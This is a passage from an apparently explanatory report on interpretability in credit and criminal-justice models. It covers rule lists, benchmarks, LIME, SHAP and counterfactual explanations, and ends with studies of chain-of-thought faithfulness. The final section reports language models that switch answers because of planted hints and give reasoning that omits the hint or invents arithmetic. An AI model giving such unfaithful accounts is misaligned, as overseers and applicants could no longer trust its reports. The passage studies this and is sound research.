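COMPAS is a commercial score of a defendant's risk of reoffending, used in bail and parole decisions in the United States. Its formula is secret. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017), which Rudin co-wrote, compared COMPAS with rule lists on records that the news organisation ProPublica had published. The records covered 6,907 people in Broward County, Florida, who received a COMPAS score before trial in 2013 or 2014. The task was to predict who would be charged with a new crime within two years, which happened to 46% of them. A medium or high COMPAS score counted as a prediction that the person would be charged.

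The group's algorithm, CORELS, searches for the rule list with the lowest sum of error rate and a penalty for length. The penalty was half a percentage point per rule, so a rule was worth including only if it reduced the error rate by at least that much. CORELS also proves that no other list built from the same candidate rules has a lower total on the training data. The group trained it on nine-tenths of the records, tested it on the remaining tenth, and repeated this until every tenth had been used for testing. The lists varied slightly between rounds. One of them predicts a new charge for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three priors, and no new charge for everyone else.

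The rule lists were right 66.5% of the time and COMPAS 66.0%. That gap is about 35 people out of 6,907, and accuracy varied by nearly two percentage points from one tenth of the data to another, so the two are tied. An even shorter list using only age and prior offences did about as well.

The tie is weak evidence that simple models can match complex ones. Neither method was good, since predicting "no" for everyone would have been right 54% of the time, and CORELS had the advantage of training on Broward County's own records. COMPAS is also a poor example of a complex model, because experts designed it from surveys and Rudin thinks it would count as interpretable if the company published it. The result is therefore mainly evidence against secrecy. The same experiment provides better evidence about complexity, because random forests and several other standard methods also did not differ significantly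 from the rule lists.

Even when two models are equally accurate, the one that needs fewer facts leaves less room for data-entry errors. COMPAS needs more than 130 facts about each person. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error, compared with about 3% for a model that needs three facts.

In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted default and then explain it. Rudin reports that interpretable models performed just as well on the contest data. An additive model from her own group won one of the prizes, although the organisers had not expected that anyone could build such a model.

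### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Much of this evidence comes from people who build interpretable models, but *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) comes from a team in which several members helped to develop complex models that it ranks. The team reviewed 1,053 datasets of the kind that fit in a spreadsheet, kept the 51 it judged sound and realistic, and set up a public leaderboard. The leaderboard ranks methods by Elo rating, as in chess, and the rating of a random forest with default settings is set at 1,000. A lead of 400 points means that the stronger method should win on about ten datasets out of eleven.

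By autumn 2026 the leaderboard had 99 entries, and *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces them all. The last column below gives the average percentage by which the error of the best of the 99 entries on each dataset was lower than the method's.

| Method | Type | Elo | Gap to the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | large pretrained network | 1,957 | 4% |
| CatBoost | hundreds of trees built in sequence | 1,400 | 17% |
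| Explainable boosting machine | additive model | 1,254 | 21% |
| Linear model | weighted sum | 988 | 34% |

The ratings imply that the additive model loses to CatBoost on about 70% of datasets and to the pretrained network on about 98%. But Elo doesn't measure the size of a win, so the last column, which compares errors, is more useful to a bank. If the additive model's error were 10, the best method's would be about 8, and CatBoost's would be somewhere in between. Whether that improvement is worth paying for would depend on the bank.

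In 2025 Rudin wrote that complex neural networks had made no real progress on noisy problems because they can't. That no longer holds for tabular data in general, since neural networks now lead the TabArena ranking by a wide margin. But the ranking doesn't separate noisy datasets from clean ones, so she may still be right about the noisiest. Liu and Yang (2026) report in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* that four types of model, from logistic regression to a neural network, scored between 0.789 and 0.794 on one set of stroke patients, on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. TabArena also leaves out data that drift over time, such as data on a bank's borrowers.

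Averages hide large differences between datasets. In *XNNTab* (2025), logistic regression, a standard linear method, scored 0.701 on one dataset, and boosted trees, a black-box model, scored 0.716. On another dataset, they scored 0.476 and 0.942 respectively. A single decision tree reached 0.844 there, so much of the gap came from choosing the wrong simple model. Additive models lose accuracy when the outcome depends mostly on many features acting jointly, according to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026).

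A bank can't tell in advance which simple model will suit its data. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, ran 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. For yes/no outcomes such as default, they found no stable ranking of the methods, and a dataset's measurable properties did not reliably predict which method would perform best. A bank that has tried only logistic regression therefore has no basis to claim that interpretable models fail on its data.

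### Images, speech and open-ended text

For images, speech and open-ended text, no fully interpretable model performs as well as the networks now in use. The raw inputs are pixels, sound samples and word fragments, and a rule about a single pixel would mean nothing to a person reading it.

Black-box models that classify images have partial substitutes. Rudin describes networks that classify a photograph of a bird by comparing parts of it with parts of training photographs, such as a throat that resembles a sparrow's throat, and then adding up the similarities. These were about as accurate as the networks they were built from. A person can check the final sum, but a deep network still computes the similarities. Nothing comparable exists for text, and language models trained to be easier to trace perform worse than ordinary models of the same size.

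So a hospital that uses a network to read scans can't replace it with a scorecard, and it needs other measures to stand in for an explanation. In other cases an organisation can use the network only for a step whose result people can check. A bank might use one to read an applicant's payslip and return a monthly income of €2,800. The applicant can confirm that figure without knowing how the network read it, and a scorecard can then assess the application.

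### Hidden proxies and long lists

A reader can understand every rule in a model without seeing how its errors differ between groups. The Broward County rule lists never mention race, even though CORELS could have used it in one version of the experiment. Yet the lists wrongly predicted a new charge for black defendants much more often than for white ones, just as COMPAS did. Angelino and colleagues suggest that age and criminal record explain the difference, because the black defendants in the data were younger on average and had more past crimes, with an average of 4.4 compared with 2.6 for white defendants. Criminal records also reflect whom the police chose to arrest.

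In the loan example, years at the current address might be a proxy for youth or recent immigration. This is easier to suspect with an interpretable model than with a black box. To confirm it, the bank would have to compare outcomes across groups, as it would with a black box. A bank that chooses an interpretable model therefore still needs the other measures in the guidelines.

The other difficulty is that simple models can become so large that they are hard to understand. The fortieth rule in a list applies only to people whom the first thirty-nine did not cover, so nobody can understand it without knowing the earlier ones. Additive models can also become very large. In *Learning Auditable Classifier Models*, Krishnamoorthy (2026) counted over 12,000 conditions that a reviewer would have to read to check the whole of an explainable boosting machine with 30 features from breast cancer tests.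 In *BAM*, Koike (2026) adds that the joint curves for pairs of features are often so jagged that a practitioner cannot compare them with what is known about the subject.

Koike and Krishnamoorthy both propose stricter models. Koike forces every joint curve into a simple bell-like shape, and Krishnamoorthy allows each feature to appear in only one tree. In their own tests, on six and twelve datasets respectively, these models came close to the accuracy of less restricted ones. Until others have repeated those results, a bank should not rely on a vendor's claim that a model is interpretable without counting its rules.

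Rudin has a partial answer for loans, where only refusals need a reason. A bank can write its model as a long list of grounds for refusal, such as "at least four bad past debts" or "a short credit history and at least one bad debt", any one of which is enough to refuse. The list may run to hundreds of entries, but the applicant needs to see only those that applied to her. The bank should show her all of these, or she may fix one problem and be refused again because of another.

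### Making the deployer justify complexity

Rudin proposed two rules for high-stakes uses. The stricter one would ban a black box wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. The milder one would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The milder rule is easier to enforce, because a regulator can demand a report without first proving that an interpretable model performs as well.

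In 2023 the European Banking Authority gave similar but milder advice, telling banks that use machine learning in their capital models to avoid complexity unless a significant improvement in prediction justifies it. The advice doesn't cover decisions about individual loans, but the same reasoning applies to them. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would let supervisors accept less explainability in return for better performance, with safeguards, but someone would still have to measure the improvement.

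The usual way to measure it is a *challenger model*, a simpler rival that the bank tests on the same data. The bank might train both models on loans from 2021 to 2023 and test them on loans from 2024. Suppose that, at the same number of approvals, 300 of every 10,000 borrowers default under the additive model and 290 under the black box. The bank would then have to argue that avoiding ten defaults is worth leaving every refused applicant without a reason. (Both figures have a blind spot, since the bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.)

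A deployer that wants to keep its black box has an incentive to build a weak challenger. Rudin complains that researchers do this too, tuning their own method carefully and its rivals badly. A regulator could insist that a separate team build the challenger with the same features and the same amount of time, and that the deployer decide beforehand how large a gain would justify the complexity. If the best possible short rule list still predicts badly, a certificate of optimality like the one from CORELS lets the deployer show that the problem is the short-list format or the candidate rules, rather than a half-hearted search.

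A bank can also keep the traditional model and use a complex one only to challenge and fine-tune it, which is one of the options in the insurance supervisors' 2025 guidance, as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarise it. The bank could run the black box in the background, look at the borrowers on whom it beats the scorecard, and try to find out what the scorecard is missing. Rudin's work on New York's electrical grid shows why this can help. On a fixed dataset, the methods she tried differed by at most 1%. Being able to read the models helped her team find errors in the data, and correcting those errors improved the predictions more than changing methods did.

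For public bodies, the Alan Turing Institute in London set out an order for these decisions in a guide by Leslie (2019), in *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety*. It has four guidelines:

1. Look first at the context, the potential impact and the needs of the field.
2. Use standard interpretable techniques when possible.
3. Work through the special considerations that apply to black boxes.
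4. Think about interpretability in terms of people's capacity to understand.

A bank following this order would first consider how a refusal affects an applicant, then try the scorecard and the additive model before buying anything more complex. The last guideline is to test whether a loan officer can use the chosen model to explain a refusal, which accuracy tables don't measure.

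## Explanations computed after the fact

A bank that has tested simpler models and still prefers its black box can run a second program to work out a reason for each output. LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations are three common methods for doing this when decisions are based on a table of facts. All three feed altered versions of an applicant's file to the model and record how the output changes, but they are used to answer different questions about the applicant.

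### LIME: a simple model around one case

A model that is too complex to describe as a whole may behave almost like a weighted sum for people who closely resemble one applicant. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, built LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) on this idea. For the woman with the 9% estimate, the program works as follows:

1. It makes several thousand altered copies of her file.
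2. It runs the bank's model on each copy and records the estimated risk.
3. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the more closely the copy resembles her real file.
4. It picks a handful of facts and finds the weighted sum of them that best reproduces the recorded risks.
5. It reports the numbers in that sum as the explanation.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

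Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

Here f is the bank's model, each z is an altered copy, and Ω(g) is a penalty that rules out any g with more than a chosen number of facts. The weight is π(z) = exp(−D² / σ²), where D is the distance between z and her real file. The bank chooses σ, which sets the size of the neighbourhood. A copy at distance σ counts 37% as much as an exact copy, and one at distance 2σ counts less than 2% as much.

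The choice of neighbourhood affects the explanation. Suppose the bank's model estimates a risk of 3% for no late payments, 4% for one, 9% for two, 15% for three, and 16% for four, five or six, with everything else on her form unchanged. With all cases weighted equally for simplicity, a line fitted to those with one to three late payments rises by 5.5 percentage points per late payment, while a line fitted to all seven cases rises by only 2.5. The narrow line accounts for 99.7% of the variation in the outputs it covers and the wide one for 84%, so the program can at least report that the wide line fits less well.

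LIME is fast for small models. Ribeiro and colleagues needed under three seconds on a laptop to explain one output of a random forest with 1,000 trees, using 5,000 altered copies of the input. Explaining an output of an image network took about ten minutes.

### SHAP: sharing out the credit

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) treats the output as something the features earned together and divides the credit among them. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took the rule for dividing it from game theory, where it carries the name of Lloyd Shapley. The program starts from the model's average output for a set of reference cases. It then fills in the applicant's own facts one at a time and notes how far each one moves the output. Since the order matters, it averages over every possible order. The credit for feature i is

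φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other features, and n is the number of features. v(S) is the average output when the features in S have her values and the rest come from the reference cases. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

Suppose a loan score gives 10 points for a steady income alone, 0 for savings alone, 0 for neither and 30 for both. The bank compares an applicant who has both with somebody who has neither. If the program fills in income first, income adds 10 points and savings then adds 20. If it fills in savings first, savings adds nothing and income then adds 30. Averaging the two orders gives income 20 points and savings 10.

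Now suppose the bank compares her with an applicant who has savings but no income. Filling in her savings changes nothing, because the reference applicant already has them, and filling in her income adds 30 points whichever comes first.

| Reference applicant | Reference score | Credit to income | Credit to savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither income nor savings | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| Savings, no income | 0 | 30 | 0 |
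| Income, no savings | 10 | 0 | 20 |

The model and the applicant are the same in all three rows, and the arithmetic is correct in each. If a bank averages over several reference applicants, half matching the one in the first row and half the one in the second, income gets 25 points and savings gets 5.

Lundberg and Lee proved that only one way of dividing the credit has all three of these attractive properties. The credits and the starting value add up to the output. An absent feature gets no credit. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its credit does not fall. This theorem is the main argument for SHAP over its rivals, but the bank must still choose whom to compare the applicant with.

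A reader could also easily mistake the credits in the table for predictions of how the score would change. In the first row, savings gets 10 points, but if the applicant lost her savings, her score would fall by 20, from 30 to 10. Twenty of her 30 points come from having both income and savings, and the Shapley rule splits those evenly between the two because it has to assign every point to an individual feature.

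Three hundred features form 2^300 sets, so the software samples from them. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's method, fitting a weighted sum to altered copies, gives Shapley values if the copies get a particular set of weights. To save more work, many versions assume that the features are independent and fill in missing facts at random from other people's files. This produces applicants who could hardly exist, such as a 19-year-old with a thirty-year-old bank account.

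### Counterfactuals: a change that would alter the outcome

A counterfactual explanation tells the applicant what would have had to be different for her to get the loan. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed finding one by searching for the altered file x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is her real file, y′ is the output she needs, and d measures how far the altered file is from the real one. The program raises λ step by step until the model's output is close enough to y′. As a measure of distance they suggest

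d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance between people's values for feature k and the median. Dividing by it makes a change in income comparable with a change in years at an address. Adding up plain differences, rather than squared ones, favours answers that alter only a few facts.

The applicant in the loan example scored 67 points on the scorecard and needed 80. Any one of three changes would have closed the gap. The last column assumes typical spreads of €600 in income, two years at an address and one late payment.

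| Change | Distance in the scorecard's own units | Distance relative to typical spread |
|---|---|---|
| €325 more income a month | 3.25 | 0.54 |
| 2.6 more years at her address | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| One late payment fewer | 1 | 1 |

The nearest change is one fewer late payment if distance is measured in the scorecard's own units, and €325 more income if it is measured relative to the typical spread. Each statement is true, and the bank's choice of distance measure determines which one the applicant hears.

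A poorly chosen distance measure can produce nonsensical counterfactuals. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, admission test score and race, then looked for the smallest changes to a student's data that would make the predicted grade exactly average. With ordinary squared distance, one student with a grade average of 2.7 would have needed an 8.4, on an American scale that normally stops at 4. When each feature was scaled by its spread, the same student would have needed a 2.9 and a test score of 34 instead of 18. For every black student in their examples, the nearest counterfactual included changing the student's race to white.

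Explaining a photograph's label by finding the nearest image that gets a different label mostly fails, because the two images usually differ only by specks that nobody can see. Security researchers use nearly the same search to trick image classifiers.

### Two methods, two explanations

For the toy loan score, LIME with a very small neighbourhood would give income 30 points and savings 20, the amounts the applicant would lose if either one were missing. SHAP gives 20 and 10 when the applicant is compared with one who has neither. Both results are correct because they measure different things, but someone who sees only the numbers won't know that.

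Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, asked 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies how often explanation methods disagree. Twenty-two almost always ran several methods on the same output, and 21 had often seen them disagree. One described a loan refusal where a past bankruptcy counted towards the refusal under one method and against it under another. Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets, using measures such as the share of top-ranked features that two explanations have in common, and found that the methods often disagreed. They also showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86% of the responses, the participants either applied an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do. The samples are small, but the participants used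 these methods in their work.

Explanation methods can differ even on whether a feature raises or lowers a model's estimate. In *Rule of Thumb*, Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026) explained a random forest's estimate that one person had a 23.5% chance of diabetes. Her age of 30 raised the estimate according to SHAP but lowered it according to their own method.

Using a single method does not make explanations stable either. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, trained a linear model and a random forest on a diabetes dataset. The two gave the same prediction for 94% of the test cases, yet SHAP could explain them quite differently even where they agreed. This may be reasonable, since two models can reach the same answer in different ways. The result of a second experiment, on breast cancer data, is harder to justify.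 The SHAP explanations of a model that was right 96% of the time were hard to tell apart from those of the same kind of model trained on randomly shuffled diagnoses, so a doctor could not have told from the explanation whether the model had learned anything.

### What a credit does not reveal

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that knowing how much a feature added to a prediction does not, in general, justify concluding that changing the feature would change the prediction. People tend to draw that conclusion when they read, for example, that income added three points to an applicant's risk.

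An applicant wants to know how the model behaves near her own case, and the credits assigned to features don't show this. Suppose a bank estimates risk from income alone. The applicant earns €2,800 and gets an estimate of 9%, while the average for the reference group is 6%. The credits have to add up to the difference, so income, the only feature, gets 3 percentage points. The model might estimate 10% for someone on €2,700 and 8% for someone on €2,900, or the reverse. Income gets 3 points in both cases, as long as the reference average stays at 6%, because the credit depends on how the applicant compares with a group whose incomes may be far from hers.

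The theorem extends this to models with many features. It covers every method that is *complete*, meaning that the credits add up to the difference between the output and the reference average, and *linear*, meaning that when a model simply adds up separate effects, each feature gets the credit for its own effect. SHAP has both properties. So does Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks. Suppose an auditor uses such credits to test whether raising a feature raises the output. Let the *sensitivity* of her test be the chance that it detects this when it is true, and the *specificity* the chance that it rules it out when it is false, each in the worst case. Then

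sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

She could do that by tossing a coin. The same limit applies to testing whether the model responds to the feature at all.

The result holds for any class of models flexible enough to include functions made of straight pieces, which covers ordinary neural networks. It does not hold for linear models, where the credits are reliable. It also describes the worst case, and the credits might be more reliable for trained models. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, one of them about credit approval, and compared the credits with what happened when they changed one feature at a time. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. On tabular data, LIME sometimes did much better, probably because it relies on the model's behaviour near the case being explained, but sometimes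 it did no better than guessing. On images, every method was near chance. The experiments used only neural networks, so they don't show how well SHAP works on tree-based models.

Their alternative is to change a feature and run the model again to see whether the output changes. They calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to detect, with over 90% probability and no false alarms, whether changing ten features by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. This assumes that the output never changes faster than the features do. The number of runs rises steeply with the number of features varied together, but by the same formula, a bank that wants to check one fact on one form needs only five.

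Another repair is to give credit to groups of features as well as single ones. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that single-feature credits can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and that credits for groups can succeed. For the toy loan score, such an explanation would give 10 points for income and 20 for having income and savings together.

### Models built to look harmless

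The altered copies that LIME and SHAP rely on often don't resemble any real person, and a dishonest lender can exploit this. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) demonstrated the method in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, starting with a model that decided purely by a protected characteristic. For defendants in the COMPAS data, it predicted high risk for every African American and for nobody else. They then trained a detector, a random forest of 100 trees, to tell real files from altered copies. The combined model applied the racist rule to files that looked real and a harmless rule to the rest. Real people therefore got racist decisions, while the explanation program got mostly harmless ones because it mostly sent altered copies.

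The table shows how often this moved the protected characteristic out of first place in the explanation when the harmless rule used a single feature. The last column gives the share of real cases in which the model disguised to fool SHAP still made the same decision as the original.

| Data (number of cases) | Protected characteristic | LIME fooled | SHAP fooled | Decisions unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
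| COMPAS (6,172) | race | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| US communities and crime (1,994) | share of white residents | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German credit (1,000) | sex | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The models disguised against LIME kept all of their original decisions, and varying LIME's neighbourhood did not help expose the disguise. SHAP was harder to fool, because its credits have to add up and some of the credit tends to fall on the real cause. Disguising a model against SHAP also changed up to a quarter of its decisions.

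An auditor who ignored the explanations and compared decisions by race would have seen at once that the COMPAS model discriminated. The attack works only on someone who accepts an explanation as evidence of whether a model discriminates. It also requires fraud, which would leave traces in the code.

*SHLIME* (2025) is one attempt to close this gap. Rawal and colleagues offer another, which never sends altered copies of cases to the model. Their program takes the real cases and the outputs they received, leaves out a random selection of facts from each, and learns a number for every value of every feature so that the numbers for the remaining facts add up to a good estimate of the output. In ten repetitions of the attack, SHAP and LIME ranked the hidden characteristic first in at most 5% of explanations, with one exception. The new method ranked it first in more than 89% of explanations in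 every repetition, and in 100% in six of them.

The improvement against this attack is large, but the method measures how well a fact *predicts* the output, which a fact can do without the model using it. In Rudin's example, race predicts the output of a model that uses age and criminal record, but not race, to predict rearrest. The harmless features in these tests were uncorrelated with the protected ones, which made the task easier. The method also assigns each value of a feature one number for the whole population, so two applicants who each have two late payments get the same number for them, even if the bank's model penalises one applicant far more because of her income.

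### When the explainer has a stake in the answer

A bank does not need to cheat to get an explanation that suits it. Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative settings, where everyone wants the same thing, from adversarial ones. An engineer looking for a fault in her own model wants the most revealing explanation she can get. A bank that has refused a loan wants one that the applicant can't use against it, and it has several innocent-looking ways to obtain one:

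- It can choose the method. For one person in a dataset on incomes, SHAP gave a large share of the credit to the first of twelve features, while a method based on counterfactuals ranked the ninth highest.
- It can choose the settings, such as LIME's neighbourhood or the distance used for counterfactuals.
- It can choose the reference cases, which in the toy loan score could move all the credit from savings to income.
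- It can choose among equally accurate models, which have different explanations.

A single decision may have very many counterfactual explanations. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 for each person in a German credit dataset with 20 features. Suppose the bank's model has a glitch that penalises people who opened an account in March. The bank could tell a refused applicant that she would have got the loan if she had opened her account in April, or if she had €400 more income a month. Both might be true, but the bank has a strong incentive to choose the income explanation, because the other would give her good grounds for complaint.

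Bordt and colleagues argue that checking explanations for correctness cannot solve this, because a complicated model has no single true reason to check them against. Even to test whether an explanation has anything to do with the model, an examiner must be able to run the model. If she can run it, she no longer needs the explanation, because she can test for discrimination directly with cases she chooses. They conclude that in adversarial settings these explanations are pointless or even harmful, since they make a decision look more objective than it is.

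This is convincing for an examiner but less so for the applicant, who cannot run the bank's model and may otherwise get no information at all. A regulator could also remove much of the bank's freedom by prescribing the method, settings and reference group in advance, much as accounting rules prescribe one of several defensible ways to value a building. The prescribed choice would be somewhat arbitrary, and the bank could still choose the model, but it could not tailor the method, settings or reference group to each complaint.

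### What someone can check

An auditor with access to the model can check a counterfactual in one run. She enters the applicant's file with €400 more income and sees whether the estimate falls below 6%. If it does, the counterfactual is true, regardless of the method that produced it. The change may not be the smallest that works, because nobody has a fast general way to find the smallest one for large networks. She also needs the version of the model that made the decision, so the bank must have kept it.

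For LIME, the auditor can measure the fit, as with the two lines for late payments, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggested showing that figure to the user. But a program usually measures the fit on its own altered copies. In the attack by Slack and colleagues, a simple, harmless rule governed nearly all of those copies, so the fit could have been excellent while the explanation was wrong about every real defendant. The auditor should therefore also measure the fit on real applicants who resemble the one in question.

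SHAP offers less to check. The credits must add up to the right total, but they did so in all three rows of the loan table, so checking the total only tests the arithmetic. If the bank discloses its reference cases, an auditor can repeat the calculation to check it, but she still won't know whether the bank chose a sensible comparison.

Researchers can also test a method on models whose reasons they already know. Ribeiro and colleagues trained simple models on book and film reviews, limiting each model to ten words per review, and LIME recovered more than 90% of those words on average. Such a test can expose a bad method, but it uses models that needed no explanation. In *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI*, Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez (2025) recommend testing the actual system by varying the reasons that an explanation gives, in hypothetical cases, and seeing whether the system's behaviour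 changes. The scoresheet has suppliers state how reliable their explanations are and what they did to ensure it.

### Why a true counterfactual can be bad advice

A counterfactual describes what the model would have done with a different file, not what will happen if the applicant changes her life. She may be unable to make the change, as with the law students whose counterfactual was a different race. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that a single counterfactual may mention only facts a person can't change, even when there are others she could, and recommend giving several.

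Changing one fact can also change others. According to the scorecard, €325 more a month would have got the applicant her loan. Suppose she takes this as advice and finds a job in another city that pays €400 more. Her income is now worth 128 points instead of 112, but her years at her current address fall from three to zero. Her new score is 128 + 0 − 60 = 68, which is one point more than before and still too low for the loan. The counterfactual was true, but it assumed that only her income would change, and she couldn't take this job without moving.

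The bank may also have replaced its model by the time she returns. Bordt and colleagues used one model to generate counterfactuals for a typical person in the German credit data, and fewer than half worked for another model. The two models were of quite different types, and an updated version of the same model would probably differ less. Still, someone who spends a year saving to meet a target would want to know that it will still apply.

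A counterfactual also doesn't show which facts played no part in a decision. It describes only one of many changes that would have led to a different result, so race may still have affected the decision even if the counterfactual leaves it out. But if changing only a person's race changes the outcome, the model's treatment of that person depends on race. In the law school example, the counterfactuals for black students revealed the bias, while those for white students could leave race unchanged.

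### Which method for which purpose

LIME and SHAP are adequate for debugging, because the engineer has no reason to deceive herself and a false lead wastes only an afternoon. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a model that distinguished online posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them from the atheist group. On web pages about the same two subjects, the model's accuracy fell to 57%. In a separate test with photographs, most of the students who saw LIME's explanations worked out that a model was recognising wolves by the snow behind them. In both cases, someone could confirm the suspicion by removing the words or the snow and running the model again.

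Supervisors can use these methods to decide where to look, but should not accept them as proof that a model is sound or fair. This matters because SHAP is one of the two techniques that British financial firms use most, according to a 2024 survey cited by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues. They also summarise the insurance supervisors' 2025 guidance, which lets supervisors require tools such as SHAP or LIME as a condition of using a complex system. The guidance adds that insurers could consider a simpler model where the risks are high or the tools fall short. Given the theorem and the attacks, using a simpler model deserves more weight than relying on these tools.

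Supervisors also need access to the model itself. Without it, auditors often train an imitation on the outputs they can observe and explain the imitation instead. Rawal and colleagues repeated a journalistic audit of Amazon's product rankings this way. SHAP ranked the features differently for two imitations that were each right 69% of the time, so Amazon could have blamed any finding on the choice of imitation.

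An applicant who wants to know what to change should get counterfactuals. Credits assigned to each factor are a poor substitute, even in plain language. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reproduce an example sentence that tells insurance customers their driving history had a 40% impact on the premium, their type of vehicle 30% and their location 20%. A customer cannot tell from this whether a smaller car would save her money. The counterfactual "your mortgage would have been approved if your average debt was 15% lower", another of their examples, at least gives an applicant a target.

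For that target to be worth pursuing, the bank should offer several counterfactuals, restrict them to facts she can change, and rerun the model with the likely side effects of those changes included. It should also promise to honour the counterfactuals for a fixed period, say six months, because it may have replaced the model by the time she comes back.

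## A language model's own account of its reasoning

A bank could also give the applicant's file to a language model as text and ask whether to approve the loan. Asking the model for its reasons would be easier than using LIME or SHAP. The model might reply that two late payments and a modest income make the loan too risky. A careful loan officer might write the same sentence, and the applicant could understand and dispute it. But the reply explains the refusal only if the late payments and income actually led to it.

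### Reasons before and after the answer

A language model produces text one word fragment at a time, computing each fragment from all the text before it. If the bank asks for reasons after the model has recommended refusal, the model writes them as a continuation of text that already includes the recommendation. Those reasons cannot have influenced the recommendation, and nothing in the procedure ensures that they match the calculation that produced it.

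*Reasoning models* write out steps before they answer, often at length. Researchers call this text a *chain of thought*. The model computes its answer from text that includes these steps, so they can influence the answer, but they don't have to, because the model can still draw on the file directly.

A language model's account of its reasoning is separate from the computation that produced its answer, which researchers can trace only in part. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) recounts how Lindsey and colleagues traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition of 36 and 59. The model combined remembered patterns, such as one for adding something near 36 to something near 60, with features that do arithmetic. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one. That method also gives 95, so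 nobody could tell from the answer that the account was wrong.

For someone who wants to dispute a decision, a faithful account must mention what changed the answer. Suppose a model rejects a loan application but would have approved it if the file had not included a branch manager's remark that the applicant seemed unreliable. An account that mentions only late payments is unfaithful, even if every sentence in it is true, because it omits the remark.

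The definition from Barez and colleagues also requires the steps to be sound and the answer to depend on them. If someone can replace a step with its opposite and still get the same answer, that step was irrelevant. The narrower definition misses such steps, but it is easier to measure.

### The hint test

The standard experiment plants a cause and checks whether the written reasoning mentions it:

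1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different, wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours C.
3. Keep only the cases where the answer changed to the hinted one.
4. Count how many of these mention the hint's influence in the written reasoning.

The result is a simple fraction:

mention rate = (changed answers whose reasoning mentions the hint) / (all answers that changed to the hinted one)

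The third step is needed because a model that ignored the hint has no influence to report. Some switches to the hinted answer are also accidental. On a question with four options, a model that switched its answer at random would choose the hinted one a third of the time. To reduce this problem, *CRoS* (2026) uses only open-ended questions that the model answers correctly without the hint.

Turpin and colleagues ran an early version in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to Barez and colleagues, Turpin's team reordered the options in a multiple-choice prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models wrote detailed arguments for the wrong answers and never mentioned the ordering.

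Those models had no special training in reasoning before they answered. Reasoning models did better in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025). DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the hints 59% of the time, against 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model. *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, an Anthropic study from the same year, reported lower rates of about 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 39% for DeepSeek-R1. In one example, the researchers added a false answer of 4 to a trigonometry problem, and the model wrote out a derivation with invented arithmetic that ended in 4.

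### Measurements from 2026

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The answer changed to the hinted one in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. This rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, with no clear link to model size.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, so three studies of a model with the same name have produced rates of 39%, 59% and 75%. Young attributes the difference from Anthropic's figure to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. The rate also depends on the judge. One language model read the reasoning in all these cases and gave the 69.7%, while a combination of keyword searches and three other models gave 82.6% for the same cases. A vendor who quotes a single faithfulness score should therefore say which hints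 and which judge were used.

The kind of hint made a large difference:

| Hint | Reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| A tag in the question marks this answer as correct | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

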